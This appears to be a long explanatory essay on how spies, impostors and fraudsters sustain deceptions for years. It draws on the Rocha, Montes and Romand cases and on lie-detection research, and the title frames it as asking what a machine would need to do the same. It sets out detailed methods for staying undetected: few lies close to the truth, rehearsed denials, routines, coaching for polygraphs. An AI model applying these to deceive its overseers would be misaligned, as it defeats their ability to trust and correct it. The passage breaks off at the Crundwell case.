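# How spies, fraudsters and insiders keep up a deception for years, and what a machine would need to do the same

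## What a long deception must keep consistent, and how long real ones last

Sustained deception means keeping other people in a false belief for months or years. Spies do it to the agencies that employ them, fraudsters to their clients, and some people to their spouses. It seems like hard mental work, because a liar has to know what is true, remember what he said instead, and act consistently with the lie in front of people who may compare notes. Can a mind that relies on limited memory and rules of thumb keep that up for years?

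Some people now argue that an AI system could not keep a false story consistent for long, because a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a large collection of shallow rules.

People often rely on shallow rules too. These heuristics are simple rules or habits that give a usable response without working through the whole problem. A shopper who always buys the second-cheapest wine is using one. So is a man with a secret who calls his job dull whenever anyone asks about it, then asks about theirs. He only has to notice that the conversation has turned to work, without running through his whole false story.

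Most of the other terms come from espionage. A cover story is the false account a deceiver gives of who they are or what they are doing. A legend is a complete false biography that an intelligence service builds and supports with documents. An illegal is an intelligence officer who lives abroad under a legend and without diplomatic cover, so no embassy can claim immunity for him if he is arrested. Illegals have outlasted the Cold War. BISI's *US–Russia Espionage Dynamics amid the War in Ukraine*, an analysis from a British research institute, describes secret Russian programmes in Brazil for producing them.

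An insider is someone who abuses access that an organisation has legitimately given them. Insiders who spy typically work with a handler, the intelligence officer who directs them and receives their information. In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, Wilder (2017) says the handler aims to keep the spy undetected and the information flowing. A spy with a good handler is therefore not doing all the thinking alone, which matters for the question about memory.

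An illegal has to keep far more lies consistent than an insider does. He has an invented childhood, invented parents and an invented reason for his accent, while the insider uses his real name, schooling and job and may have only one large fact to hide.

Victor Manuel Rocha, an insider, worked for the US State Department from 1981 to 2002, served as ambassador to Bolivia, and spent a year on the National Security Council with responsibility for Cuba, according to Benjamin (2023), in *Justice Department Accuses Former U.S. Ambassador of Being a Cuban Spy*. He was a Cuban agent throughout. Rocha told an undercover FBI agent posing as his new Cuban contact that he had "created the legend of a right-wing person", as Law & Crime reports from the criminal complaint. This is a looser use of "legend" than the one above, since Rocha made up a set of opinions but his name and career were genuine.

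### Four kinds of consistency

A cover story of any size can come apart in four ways.

What a deceiver says today has to be consistent with what he said before. If he got out of a dinner in March by inventing a sick aunt, he can't safely tell the same host in June that he has no living relatives. But he doesn't have to keep saying the same thing. Friends of Rocha recall that he embraced socialism in his youth, as Thrush, Londoño and colleagues report. He later presented himself as a conservative hostile to Havana, which was a plausible change because many people change their politics between twenty and forty.

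Statements to different people have to agree too. A teenager tells her mother that she is studying at a friend's house and tells her father that she is at the cinema. Either story would do on its own, and the trouble starts when the parents talk to each other. Here the deceiver has to keep track of who has heard what, and the burden can grow quickly: ten listeners with ten different versions make 45 pairs of people who might compare notes. (If all ten have heard the same version, there are no mismatched pairs, however much they gossip.)

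A deceiver's statements must also agree with records. If a job applicant claims a degree but the university's register has no such graduate, remembering the story flawlessly for twenty years won't help. Records can preserve the deceiver's own words too. When Rocha applied for US citizenship in the 1970s, he declared that he had no affiliation with the Communist Party and had committed no crime for which he had escaped arrest. Decades later, the Justice Department filed a civil complaint to revoke his citizenship, in which it contrasted those declarations with covert work for Cuba that it dated from 1973.

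Finally, conduct has to fit the claimed role. An employee on sick leave with a bad back can be exposed without being questioned if a neighbour sees him carrying a sofa up the stairs. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to the KGB, paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning $62,000 a year. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) lists this among the blunders of otherwise competent agents. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, found reports of unexplained affluence during the spying in 44 of them.

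Conduct may well be the easiest of the four to keep consistent, even though it goes on all day. Rocha told the undercover agent that Cuban intelligence had instructed him to lead a "normal life". That rule is very simple, and he could follow it through breakfast, the commute and most of a working week without recalling any detail of a false story. If limited memory is a problem for a long-term deceiver, it mainly affects what he says, and much less what he does or what is on file.

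### How long espionage lasts

Herbig's study is a good source on how long real deceptions last, because it records how long each of its 209 subjects spied. She worked for the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, which has collected American espionage cases for three decades, and her report draws on open sources such as court papers, press accounts and biographies. Most of the 209 were convicted. The rest include people who defected, died before trial or bargained for a lesser charge, provided there was clear evidence of espionage. She groups them by the year they began spying.

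| Began | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Spied under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 (26%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 12 (18%) |
| All | 209 | 54 | 38 | 61 | 56 (27%) |

The percentages are shares of everyone in the row, including the 54 people whom the authorities stopped before they had handed anything over. Herbig reads the decline from 37% to 26% to 18% as heartening news for counterespionage, but we can learn very little from those 54 cases about how hard it is to continue spying, as opposed to starting. Of the 155 others, who did pass information, 56 (36%) lasted five years or more. By comparison, a typical workplace fraud lasts about a year.

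The same correction removes the drop in the 1980s. Among those who passed information, the share who lasted at least five years was 40% for the first group (25 of 62), 42% for the 1980s group (19 of 45) and 25% for the last (12 of 48). This fits Herbig's account of the 1980s, in which a wave of young enlisted men volunteered to sell secrets for quick money and usually failed at the first step. Those who got past that step were about as likely as their predecessors to last five years. The later drop, from 42% to 25%, remains after the correction and needs some other explanation.

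Some cases lasted much longer than five years. An appendix to the study lists when each person started and when they were arrested, and for 18 of the 209 the gap is twenty years or more. Larry Wu-Tai Chin began passing information to China in 1952 and was not arrested until November 1985. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, a married couple who spied for Cuba, are listed as starting in 1980 and were arrested in June 2009.

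The time between a spy's start and arrest can, however, include years after the spying ended. Robert Lipka, who worked at the National Security Agency, spied from 1965 to 1974 by Taylor and Snow's dates, and Herbig puts his arrest in February 1996. He spied for nine years and then had to keep quiet about it for more than twenty. Keeping quiet was presumably easier, since he had no stolen documents to carry or meetings to explain, but it was still deception. The durations in the table therefore somewhat understate how long people can hide something, as opposed to how long they can steal secrets.

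They are also less precise than they look. Taylor and Snow built their own list of 139 Americans charged with spying, again from public information, and it sometimes differs from Herbig's by many years on when a person began. Robert Kim, a Navy intelligence employee who passed information to South Korea, has seventeen years of espionage in their list and about five months in Herbig's. Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, has nine years in one and under eighteen months in the other. Secret activity tends not to leave a clear starting date. Errors of this size probably don't change the broad finding that some dozens of spies had long careers, but they do make small differences between groups of sixty or seventy people unreliable.

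### What the sample leaves out

The larger difficulty is that nobody can count undetected spies. Herbig acknowledges this and adds that the authorities know of other cases that are not public.

The true durations may be longer, since the most skilled deceivers may never have been caught. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how inept many of their subjects were. Since 1976, at least 16 of them had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets for sale, and each time the FBI intercepted the approach, bought the secrets and made the arrest. One man explained his plans to a stranger in a bar who was an off-duty policeman. A list with so many inept spies on it is a poor guide to how long a careful one could last, and Taylor and Snow worry that a spy with real skill might be very hard to catch.

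But the bias can also run the other way. Every extra year of spying brings more meetings, more payments and more chances for a colleague or an ex-wife to talk. Someone who sold one document in 1983 and never did it again may be the hardest spy to find, and missing cases like that would make the known spies look longer-lasting than spies in general. Nobody knows which group of missing spies is larger. The data show that at least 56 Americans spied for five years or more, but we can't use them to estimate how often people who attempt a long deception succeed.

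Some of the decline may reflect better detection. Taylor and Snow credit the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps in national security cases and so gave prosecutors evidence that ordinary judges would accept. The Attorney General approved an average of 177 such surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, and the new court approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. Of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977, 23% were caught at their first attempt, compared with 38% of those detected from 1978 onwards. The argument is plausible, though Taylor and Snow concede that much of the evidence for it is still classified. A tap on an embassy telephone catches people as they volunteer, which fits the surge of interceptions in the 1980s. It does less to explain why spies who had already got past that point would have shorter careers after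 1990.

The fall to 25% could also be because the study ended in 2015. A spy who began in 1975 and lasted twenty years had time to appear on the list, but one who began in 2000 and lasted as long would still have been at work when the study ended. The data therefore include the short careers from the last period, while many of the long ones may be missing. Six people on Herbig's list began in 2011 or later, and none of them could have reached five years by the cut-off. Since the last group leans towards short careers whatever the true trend was, the fall is weak evidence that long deceptions have become harder.

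According to the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage*, two men spied for Russian military intelligence for nearly ten years, one of them while working for the Swedish Security Service and the armed forces. The investigation began in 2017, and the men were detained in the autumn of 2021. A Swedish version of the American study with the same end date would have missed both men, even though they had already been spying for several years by then.

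Newer European figures also leave out spies who were never caught. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) analysed 70 espionage cases that ended in conviction between 2008 and 2024, and Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports that one-time actors now appear alongside networks. If one-time actors come to make up a larger share of cases, the average spying career will shorten, much as it did in America in the 1980s, without making it any harder for a patient insider to keep up a deception.

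Rocha, the most striking of the later additions, is absent from the American list of 209. Prosecutors charged him in December 2023 and he pleaded guilty, ending what the Justice Department called "more than four decades of betrayal and deceit". The start date in the civil complaint places him among the people who began between 1947 and 1979. The count for that group should be the most nearly complete, yet investigators had had 42 years to find him by 2015.

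## Telling few lies and staying close to the truth

Rocha, the Cuban agent who became a US ambassador, could tell anyone in Miami that he had gone to Yale and then forget he had said it. He really had gone there, so the university's records would confirm it. Facts already agree with each other, so a deceiver who tells the truth doesn't have to remember what he said to stay consistent. If Rocha had made up a year in Lisbon, he would have had to remember which year it was and avoid ever placing himself somewhere else in it.

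The simplest way for a deceiver to have less to remember is to invent very little. This helps more than one might expect, because the number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the number of inventions.

### Counting the pairs

Any two facts that someone has invented about himself could contradict each other, so n invented facts create n(n − 1)/2 possible contradictions. Three invented facts create 3, and a hundred create 4,950.

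The number of pairs that can cause trouble is much smaller than these figures. Most pairs are unrelated, so they can't conflict. An invented allergy to shellfish, for example, can't contradict an invented degree in geology. In many of the other pairs, the deceiver told the two facts to different people, such as a landlord in 1994 and a dentist in 2003. A contradiction does harm only if somebody learns both facts, remembers them and notices that they don't fit. If one pair in a hundred met all these conditions (a made-up rate to show the scale), a hundred inventions would produce about fifty dangerous pairs, and three inventions would probably produce none.

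The formula leaves out some contradictions. Three statements can clash even when no two of them do, as when a man says that he is older than Ana, that Ana is older than Luis, and that Luis is older than him. More seriously, the formula leaves out clashes between lies and the truth. If others might know N details of a person's life, and the person lies about k of them, then k(k − 1)/2 + k(N − k) pairs of details include at least one lie. With 3 lies among 100 details, that is 3 pairs of lies plus 291 pairs of a lie and a truth.

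A total of 294 is still far below 4,950. But nearly all the danger for someone who tells few lies comes from true facts that conflict with a lie, and other people may know those facts better than he does. Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian officer who posed as a Brazilian, had to invent a childhood, which gave him many more possible contradictions to avoid.

### What liars do when they can choose

Ordinary liars also often stay close to the truth. *Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports* (Leins, Fisher and Ross, 2013) describes two studies in which liars were free to choose what their lies would contain. In the first, which had 35 participants, 67% of the liars based the false account on something they had really experienced. In the second, 86% did. Most of the individual details they gave also came from experience, and were of things that happened fairly often, had happened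 fairly recently, and were typical or routine. Much of the research on lie detection had assumed instead that a liar makes up a story about where he was, while a truth-teller recalls a memory.

The pair-counting shows why staying close to the truth is attractive. Suppose a woman wants to hide where she was on Tuesday evening and says she was at the gym. If she describes last Thursday's visit, the broken treadmill, the loud music and the walk home in the rain all fit together because they all happened. She can give a dozen details and invent only the date. She could still be caught if, for example, it didn't rain on Tuesday.

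These were small studies of people who told a single lie and didn't have to maintain it afterwards. They are decent evidence of how people choose to lie when they have to, but they don't show that the method works for ten years. Leins and colleagues were mainly interested in what their result meant for lie detection. Some detection methods look for descriptions of sights, sounds and surroundings in a statement, on the theory that real memories contain more of them than imagined ones. A liar who describes a real memory but changes its date may escape detection.

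Liars' own descriptions of their methods support this. For a doctoral thesis on lies embedded in true accounts, Verigin surveyed 194 people about their deception strategies. Those who considered themselves good liars most often reported putting their lies inside truthful information, keeping the statement clear and simple, and giving a plausible account. We should not rely heavily on this, because people who think they lie well may be mistaken. The respondents who rated themselves highly also reported telling more lies of little consequence, which are easy to get away with by any method.

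Keeping the story simple also has a drawback, because an interviewer can treat a lack of detail as a warning sign. Warmelink and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions*, summarise earlier findings that liars under heavy mental load give fewer details than truth-tellers. Borrowing a real memory avoids much of this problem, since it supplies details the liar doesn't have to invent. It should also help when interviewers ask for the same story in different forms. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012), in *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, started from the expectation that liars are less able than truth-tellers to report an experience in more than one way, and would therefore be less consistent when asked to. That is reasonable to expect of someone who has memorised sentences about a room he has never seen, but much less obvious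 for someone who was in the room on another day.

### Rocha's real career

Rocha could tell the truth about much of his past. Goodman and Mustian (2024), in *Elite Miami lawyer hid in plain sight as a Yale graduate*, report that he was born in Colombia and came to New York at ten with his widowed mother. He won a scholarship to a Connecticut boarding school and graduated from Yale with honours. He then took master's degrees at Harvard and Georgetown to advance his work as a Cuban agent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint to Revoke Naturalization* (2026). Anyone could have confirmed the degrees with the universities, whose records would not have shown his secret reason for taking them.

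Much of the rest was deception by omission, which means leaving someone with a false belief without saying anything false. A colleague who worked beside Rocha for a year would assume that he served one government, and Rocha only had to not correct them. Omission adds nothing to n, but it stops working when somebody asks directly, as his employers did. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2023), FBI agent Michael Haley lists false answers that Rocha gave in 1981, 1991, 1994 and 1999 to questions such as whether he had ever acted for a foreign principal or worked for a foreign government. In the 1994 interview, before he joined the National Security Council, he told the FBI that he had no contact with Cuban nationals.

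Rocha's answers on the questionnaires span eighteen years, but he could keep them consistent with a simple heuristic, which was to deny any tie to a foreign government. The questionnaires put false statements on file, but they didn't make the deception any harder to remember.

His false politics also fit the pattern of telling few lies. Friends told Goodman and Mustian that in recent years he had played the part of an avid Trump supporter who talked tough about Cuba, and a former business partner remembered him as "fiercely anti-communist". He must have expressed those opinions a great many times, but n counts separate inventions, not repetitions. A man in Miami can learn the hardline position on Cuba from his neighbours and apply it to whatever comes up in conversation, and a sceptical listener has no record in which to look up his real opinion.

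Rocha's past actions could still have given him away. In 1994 he wrote a memo urging the Clinton administration to start dismantling trade restrictions on Cuba. Anyone who compared the memo with his later hardline talk might have wondered which was sincere.

Rocha seems to have done worse when he was specific. After he left the State Department, he and some investors tried to buy up claims for property that the Cuban government had confiscated. He went to Omaha to persuade Carolyn Chester to sell hers, and told her about a meeting he had supposedly had with her parents in Washington years before. She was almost certain that her father had been too ill to make the trip. She came away with doubts about Rocha and kept her claim. We can't be sure that he made the story up, but if he did, he was lying about something she knew far more about than he did, which wasn't true of whether he worked for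 Havana.

The FBI's undercover recordings from 2022 and 2023 show him using the truth as cover on a smaller scale. He met the agent at an outdoor food court in Miami and explained that his bank was nearby: "So, it's my legend for being here." Because the bank was real, the excuse needed no preparation and would have survived a check.

He also told the agent that, for security, he wrote nothing down and tried to memorise things, though he had very little to memorise. But he spoke of a "huge sacrifice" and of tension that he had to manage through constant self-discipline. The agent was posing as a representative of the service he had worked for, so he had a motive to sound heroic. If he was being honest, the strain came from controlling himself, not from recalling his story.

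Even a careful omission leaves traces. In January 2017 Rocha flew from Miami to Santo Domingo on his American passport, and the next day he used a Dominican passport to fly to Panama and then Havana. When he later told the undercover agent about meeting his handlers on that trip, investigators could match his account to the travel records day by day. The detour also looked odd because he had flown directly from Miami to Havana on his American passport two months earlier, and did so again in November 2017. He hadn't told a lie that the records contradicted, but anyone with a reason to read them could see what he had left out.

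For most of his career nobody had one. Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA operative, told Goodman and Mustian that a Cuban defector had named Rocha as a spy in 2006. Rodríguez thought it was a smear against a fellow anti-communist but passed it on to the CIA, which was also sceptical. Rocha's false opinions, which had taken him so little effort, therefore helped to discredit a true accusation.

Rocha was caught because the FBI received information, at some point before November 2022, that he was a Cuban agent, not because he misremembered his story. The FBI sent the undercover man to see what he would say, and Rocha told him that only someone's betrayal could put their work in danger.

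His answers started to change only when two State Department agents interviewed him on December 1, 2023. He first denied ever having met a man of the undercover agent's description, even after they showed him a picture. When they produced a photograph of him sitting with the undercover agent, he said the man had approached him, but only once. When they told him they knew of more than one meeting, he declined to comment. Blanket denial had worked for him for four decades, but it failed within a few minutes against photographic evidence. He pleaded guilty in April 2024, and the judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

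### Romand's missing job

Jean-Claude Romand told few lies too, but he had no real career to support them. He was a French medical student who avoided his exams in the mid-1970s and told his friends and family that he had passed. He later claimed to be a doctor and researcher at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, and was still claiming this in January 1993. His deception is usually said to have lasted 18 years, which fits if we count from the exams. *Jean-Claude Romand, le faux médecin condamné à perpétuité, demande sa libération* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2018) gives 15 years for his time as a false WHO doctor.

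He stayed as close to the truth as his situation allowed. According to a summary by the book site Complete Review, the university let him re-register as a second-year student for more than ten years, and he attended and studied for the same classes as everyone else. The woman he later married was a classmate, and she didn't notice. When he talked about medicine, he was drawing on lectures he had heard. Later he spent time in the public parts of the WHO building. When he was supposed to be abroad, he stayed in a hotel at Geneva airport and read a travel guide to his supposed destination, so what he told people about it afterwards could be accurate.

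Romand otherwise kept mostly quiet. The Spectator (2001) reported that he never gave out an office telephone number and that callers reached him through a pager. Deceptions like this last in large part because people don't ask questions, but Romand also gave them very little to ask about.

Much of the detail comes from *L'Adversaire*, a book by the French writer Emmanuel Carrère, who corresponded with Romand in prison. Other people could confirm the unpaid debts and the missing medical degree, but Romand spent his supposed working days alone, so he is the only witness to many of them, and an unreliable one.

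Nobody expected Rocha to have a Cuban handler, so nobody could notice that he never mentioned one. Silence wasn't enough for Romand, because he was claiming a job he didn't have. A job at a large organisation normally comes with a salary, an office, colleagues and a name in the staff directory, and he couldn't supply any of these by saying nothing. Researchers on deception distinguish between inhibition, which is holding back information that would reveal the lie, and simulation, which is producing false content to make the account look true. Inhibition tends to leave gaps, and simulation can be used to fill them.

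Money was the gap in his story that Romand most needed to fill. He and his wife had her salary and the proceeds from selling an apartment. He also took savings from relatives, telling them that he was investing the money in hedge funds and foreign ventures. A former mistress gave him 900,000 francs on the same understanding. This paid the bills, but several people believed he had invested their money and might ask for it back at any time. In 1988 his father-in-law asked for part of his. A few days later the older man died in a fall on the stairs, with Romand as the only witness. The courts treated the death as an accident, and Romand has always denied any part in it.

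The Spectator reported that he kept tax inspectors away by claiming to be a student, for which the university gave him accreditation every year. His family thought he was a senior researcher. The two stories directly contradicted each other, but this did him no harm because the inspectors and his relatives never compared them. The figure of 4,950 is an upper bound because it includes pairs like this one.

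People nearly exposed Romand by noticing that something was missing that should have been there if his story were true, not by catching him in a contradiction. An acquaintance whose husband really did work at the WHO asked Romand's wife, Florence, whether she was taking the children to the office Christmas party. In another account, which may be a different version of the same incident, the president of the local school board looked for Romand in the WHO directory around Christmas 1992, couldn't find him, and mentioned it to Florence.

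People rarely notice that something is missing unless they know to expect it. A neighbour who had never heard of a WHO Christmas party couldn't wonder why the Romands didn't go. This may partly explain why such a large gap in Romand's story went unnoticed for so many years near Geneva, where the WHO has its headquarters. It also made the danger hard for Romand to manage. He could plan and rehearse what he said, but he couldn't know which of his acquaintances would think to look in a directory.

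Nobody has established whether Florence ever confronted him. In January 1993, with his former mistress wanting her money back, he killed his wife, their two children and his parents, then set fire to the family home. Firefighters pulled him out alive. In July 1996 a court sentenced him to life in prison with a minimum of 22 years. He left prison for an abbey in 2019.

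## Routines and rehearsed answers

Romand had no job, but on working days he still had to leave the house as if he had one. Once he had found places where nobody would ask what he was doing, such as the public parts of the WHO building, he could go back to them instead of making a new plan every morning.

A routine saves effort because the deceiver works out a safe sequence once and repeats it whenever the same cue recurs, such as a Monday morning or a question about his job. If planning a secret meeting from scratch took an hour and reusing a plan that had already worked took a minute (both figures are made up for illustration), reusing one plan for 300 meetings would cut the total planning time from 300 hours to about six.

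Routines also attract little attention. Colleagues stop noticing that someone goes out every Thursday at noon, though they may well notice if he stays in one week.

A deceiver's answers can become routine too. Someone who has answered "What do you do?" with the same sentence four hundred times recites it from memory. Psychologists have tried to measure, in thousandths of a second, how much that kind of repetition helps.

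### What a single lie costs

Much of this research uses the Sheffield lie test. A question such as "Did you drink water?" appears on a screen, and the colour of the answer labels shows whether the participant should answer truthfully or lie. A computer times each key press. Participants answer the same questions both ways, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain any extra time the lies take.

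*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants that used this test or one of three similar ones. In the 90 studies with usable averages, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The gap was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield test and 49 milliseconds in tests where people hide that they recognise something.

The delay was small, a tenth of a second, but very consistent. Such an effect is usually measured by d, the average gap divided by its standard deviation, which is roughly how much the gap varies from person to person. Suchotzki and colleagues found a d of 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means about 85% of people are slower when they lie. None of the 114 studies found a statistically significant gap in the other direction. The effect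 also appears outside student samples. In *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, offenders were substantially slower and made nearly twice as many errors when they lied.

The usual explanation is that the truth comes to mind first, and the liar then has to hold it back and say something else. In one experiment that Suchotzki and colleagues describe, participants chose their answers by moving a Nintendo Wii remote. When they lied, their hands tended to move towards the true answer first.

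These results don't show that a listener could catch a liar by his hesitation. Two earlier reviews of lies told in interviews found almost no difference in response time between lies and truthful answers (d of 0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues blame crude measurement, since the interviewers often used stopwatches and asked few questions, but they accept that their own result may not carry over to conversation. People who know how the test works can also spoil it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers. In 17 studies where the experimenters had explained the test or how to beat it, d fell to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Giving people extra mental work doesn't reliably expose liars either. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), another meta-analysis, found that it narrowed the gap between lies and truthful answers because the truthful answers slowed down.

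In a long deception, the delay measured in the laboratory matters mainly as a sign of effort. A spy at a dinner party can easily hide a delay of a tenth of a second, but he may find it harder to keep up the extra effort every day. Practice could make that easier.

### What practice changes

In *Learning to Lie* (2012), Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues gave the Sheffield test to 42 students in three groups of 14. All three groups told equal numbers of lies and truths at the start and end. During the 540 training trials in between, one group lied three-quarters of the time, one half the time and one a quarter of the time. The experimenters varied the proportion of lies on one set of questions and kept a second set evenly split throughout, to see whether any benefit would carry over to the second set.

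Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, set a task closer to living under a false identity. Their 48 participants, in Jinhua, China, had to claim a stranger's name, birth date and home town as their own and deny their real ones. After a first round, a control group did an unrelated task. The experimenters told a second group that slow answers gave away their lies and asked them to speed up. A third group got the same instructions and also practised lying 360 times.

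The table shows the lie cost, meaning the extra time that a lie took compared with a truth.

| Experiment | Group | Questions | Cost before (ms) | Cost after (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Bockstaele and colleagues | Mostly lies in training | Trained | 111 | 24 |
| | Half lies | Trained | 226 | 131 |
| | Mostly truths | Trained | 189 | 269 |
| | Mostly lies in training | Other | 222 | 180 |
| | Half lies | Other | 148 | 171 |
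| | Mostly truths | Other | 163 | 127 |
| Hu and colleagues | Advice only | Same throughout | 112 | 63 |
| | Advice and practice | Same throughout | 109 | 16 |

The contrast between 24 and 269 milliseconds overstates the effect of practice. The students who mostly lied already needed the least extra time to lie on those questions before any training, presumably by chance. Their extra time then fell by 87 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the group that lied half the time. They differed most clearly from the students who mostly told the truth, for whom lying became harder. With 14 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the study can't show much more than that.

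Hu and colleagues offer better evidence that practice helps. The extra time people took to lie did not change in the control group, fell by nearly half with advice alone, and almost disappeared with practice. The remaining 16 milliseconds were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but with 16 people in the group, the study could easily have missed a small real difference. However, Johnson and colleagues had concluded in 2005 that even thousands of practice trials were unlikely to remove the difficulty of lying, and *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects through a transfer* still describes the debate as heated.

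The three groups did not differ significantly on the untrained questions. Practice seems to make a particular lie easier without making anyone a better liar in general. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes an experiment by Vrij and colleagues that fits this pattern. Interviewers asked questions that liars would not have prepared for, such as a request to draw the layout of a place. The liars struggled more than the truth-tellers, and the answers were enough to classify 80% of the participants correctly.

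This can conflict with the advice to tell few lies. Someone who nearly always tells the truth, as Rocha did, may find each lie harder to tell, as the students who mostly answered truthfully did. The obvious remedy is to have very few lies and rehearse exactly those. Rocha's denial of any tie to a foreign government was short enough to rehearse and covered most of the dangerous questions he was likely to face.

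The participants in these experiments, though, pressed keys for about an hour, lied because an experimenter told them to, and had nothing to lose. A real deceiver gets far more practice than 360 trials, which should make his lies easier than theirs. But he also has to choose his words, watch the listener's face and worry about prison. We can't tell from these experiments whether the extra practice outweighs those extra demands over twenty years.

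### Forgetting what really happened

Repetition may affect a liar's memory as well as his speed. Some people tell a lie so often that they come to believe it. This would make a long deception easier to keep up, since they would no longer have to hold back the truth.

The psychologists Henry Otgaar and Alysha Baker argued in 2018 that the effect of lying on memory depends on the kind of lie. Someone who falsely denies that a thing happened may later forget having talked about it. In a typical experiment, participants see an event, and some of them falsely deny having seen details that an interviewer asks about. The deniers are later more likely than truthful participants to say that the interviewer never raised those details, although they usually still remember the event itself. A liar who makes something up has to imagine it, and he can later mistake what he imagined for a memory.

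A spy who answers "no" to every question about foreign contacts can forget an old interview with little harm, because he will say "no" again next time. A fabricator who starts to believe his own story is at greater risk. He will tell it fluently, but if he no longer knows which parts are false, he won't know which questions to avoid.

Someone who still meets a handler probably can't forget that he is a spy, because the meetings keep reminding him. Self-deception seems more likely with an old lie that nobody has mentioned for years, such as a false war record, than with one that requires work every week.

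### Ana Montes's rules

Ana Montes had spying to do every week. She was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and like Rocha she used her real name and had a real career. At a dinner in New York in December 1984, she agreed to help the Cubans. She joined the DIA the following September and spied until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She needed a way to keep getting secrets out of a guarded building for sixteen years.

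Ana Montes never carried any documents out of work. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), guards searched bags at random, so she memorised what she read and wrote it up at home on a laptop. OnCuba News quotes Peter Lapp, an FBI agent on the case, as saying that she then handed over a floppy disk during a long Sunday lunch in a Chinese restaurant.

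From about January 1986 until late 1998, she met her handlers every two or three weeks, usually on a weekend, in restaurants near a Metro station. If she kept to that schedule, she had about 220 to 340 meetings. Her handlers sent her messages by shortwave radio. She listened at set times to a voice reading numbers, and a program on her laptop turned the numbers into text.

At the office, she looked up only subjects she could explain as part of her job, because she assumed the DIA could trace her computer searches. She told the Cubans she would not go after information outside her own field. She tried not to say or write anything she couldn't support with available intelligence, and she learned to keep her politics to herself.

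Each of these rules settled many decisions in advance. To decide whether to open a tempting file, Montes only had to know whether it was on her subject, and didn't have to weigh its value against the chance that someone would ask why she had opened it. Most of the rules would also have suited an honest analyst, and the one about evidence may well have made her better at the job. Her superiors promoted her and gave her awards, so keeping up her cover and doing her work were largely the same activity.

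Montes relied heavily on memory, but she used it to hold stolen information until she could type it up. Her cover story required her to remember almost nothing. She also left the Cubans to secure the meeting places and watch for surveillance, which gave her less to think about.

The DoD Office of Inspector General says her first years as a spy were the most difficult, because she had to change how she behaved at work. As a graduate student she had argued openly against American policy in Central America. When a security investigator asked about her loyalty in June 1986, she replied that citizens were entitled to criticise their government. She later said the interview taught her to be much more careful.

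She also passed a lie-detector test. The DIA's test used an authorised set of questions about matters such as espionage and unauthorised foreign contacts, and a fixed set is the easiest kind to prepare for. Drawing on a book by the DIA investigator Scott Carmichael, Camp (2019) writes in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* that the Cubans coached her for it.

Montes's one-off lies were less secure. When she applied to the DIA, she lied about past drug use and claimed a master's degree that Johns Hopkins University was withholding because she owed it money. Camp notes that one phone call could have exposed the claim about the degree. In a 1991 security interview, Montes corrected her account of the drug use, saying the lie had bothered her, but denied any involvement with a hostile intelligence service. The DIA renewed her access to secrets.

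Her routine worked less well when something unexpected happened. At office birthday parties she fidgeted and left as soon as she could. On February 24, 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles. The DIA called Montes in the next morning, a Sunday, and she joined a task force at the Pentagon. She was in an unfamiliar office, during a crisis that involved both of her employers. A colleague later said, based on second-hand accounts, that she took a phone call, became visibly agitated and left at eight when she should have stayed until ten. Montes said she had been exhausted.

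The colleague reported her that April. He had other reasons too, including a meeting she had arranged for the day before the shootdown between US officials and members of a think tank that had just visited Cuba. When Carmichael interviewed her in November, she at first thought it was a routine review of her clearance. She relaxed when she realised he was asking about the shootdown, and her answers satisfied him. He couldn't substantiate the allegations, and she went back to work.

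But he remembered her. In 2000 he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and by his own account he settled on Montes within fifteen minutes. We can't know whether he would have thought of her so quickly without the 1996 report, but the case suggests that a break in routine can remain dangerous for years, even when the deceiver explains it successfully at the time.

The Cubans had prepared for some emergencies. Montes could call a handler's pager from a public telephone and enter one code to signal danger or another to ask for a meeting. This is still a routine, because somebody worked out the response beforehand. It helps only in emergencies the Cubans foresaw, and only if Montes recognises that one has begun.

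### Rita Crundwell's post

Montes could take a fortnight off work without much risk because she had left nothing in the office for anyone to find. Time off was riskier for Rita Crundwell, the comptroller, or chief financial officer, of Dixon, a town of about 16,000 people in Illinois, because her fraud depended on her getting to the post before anyone else.

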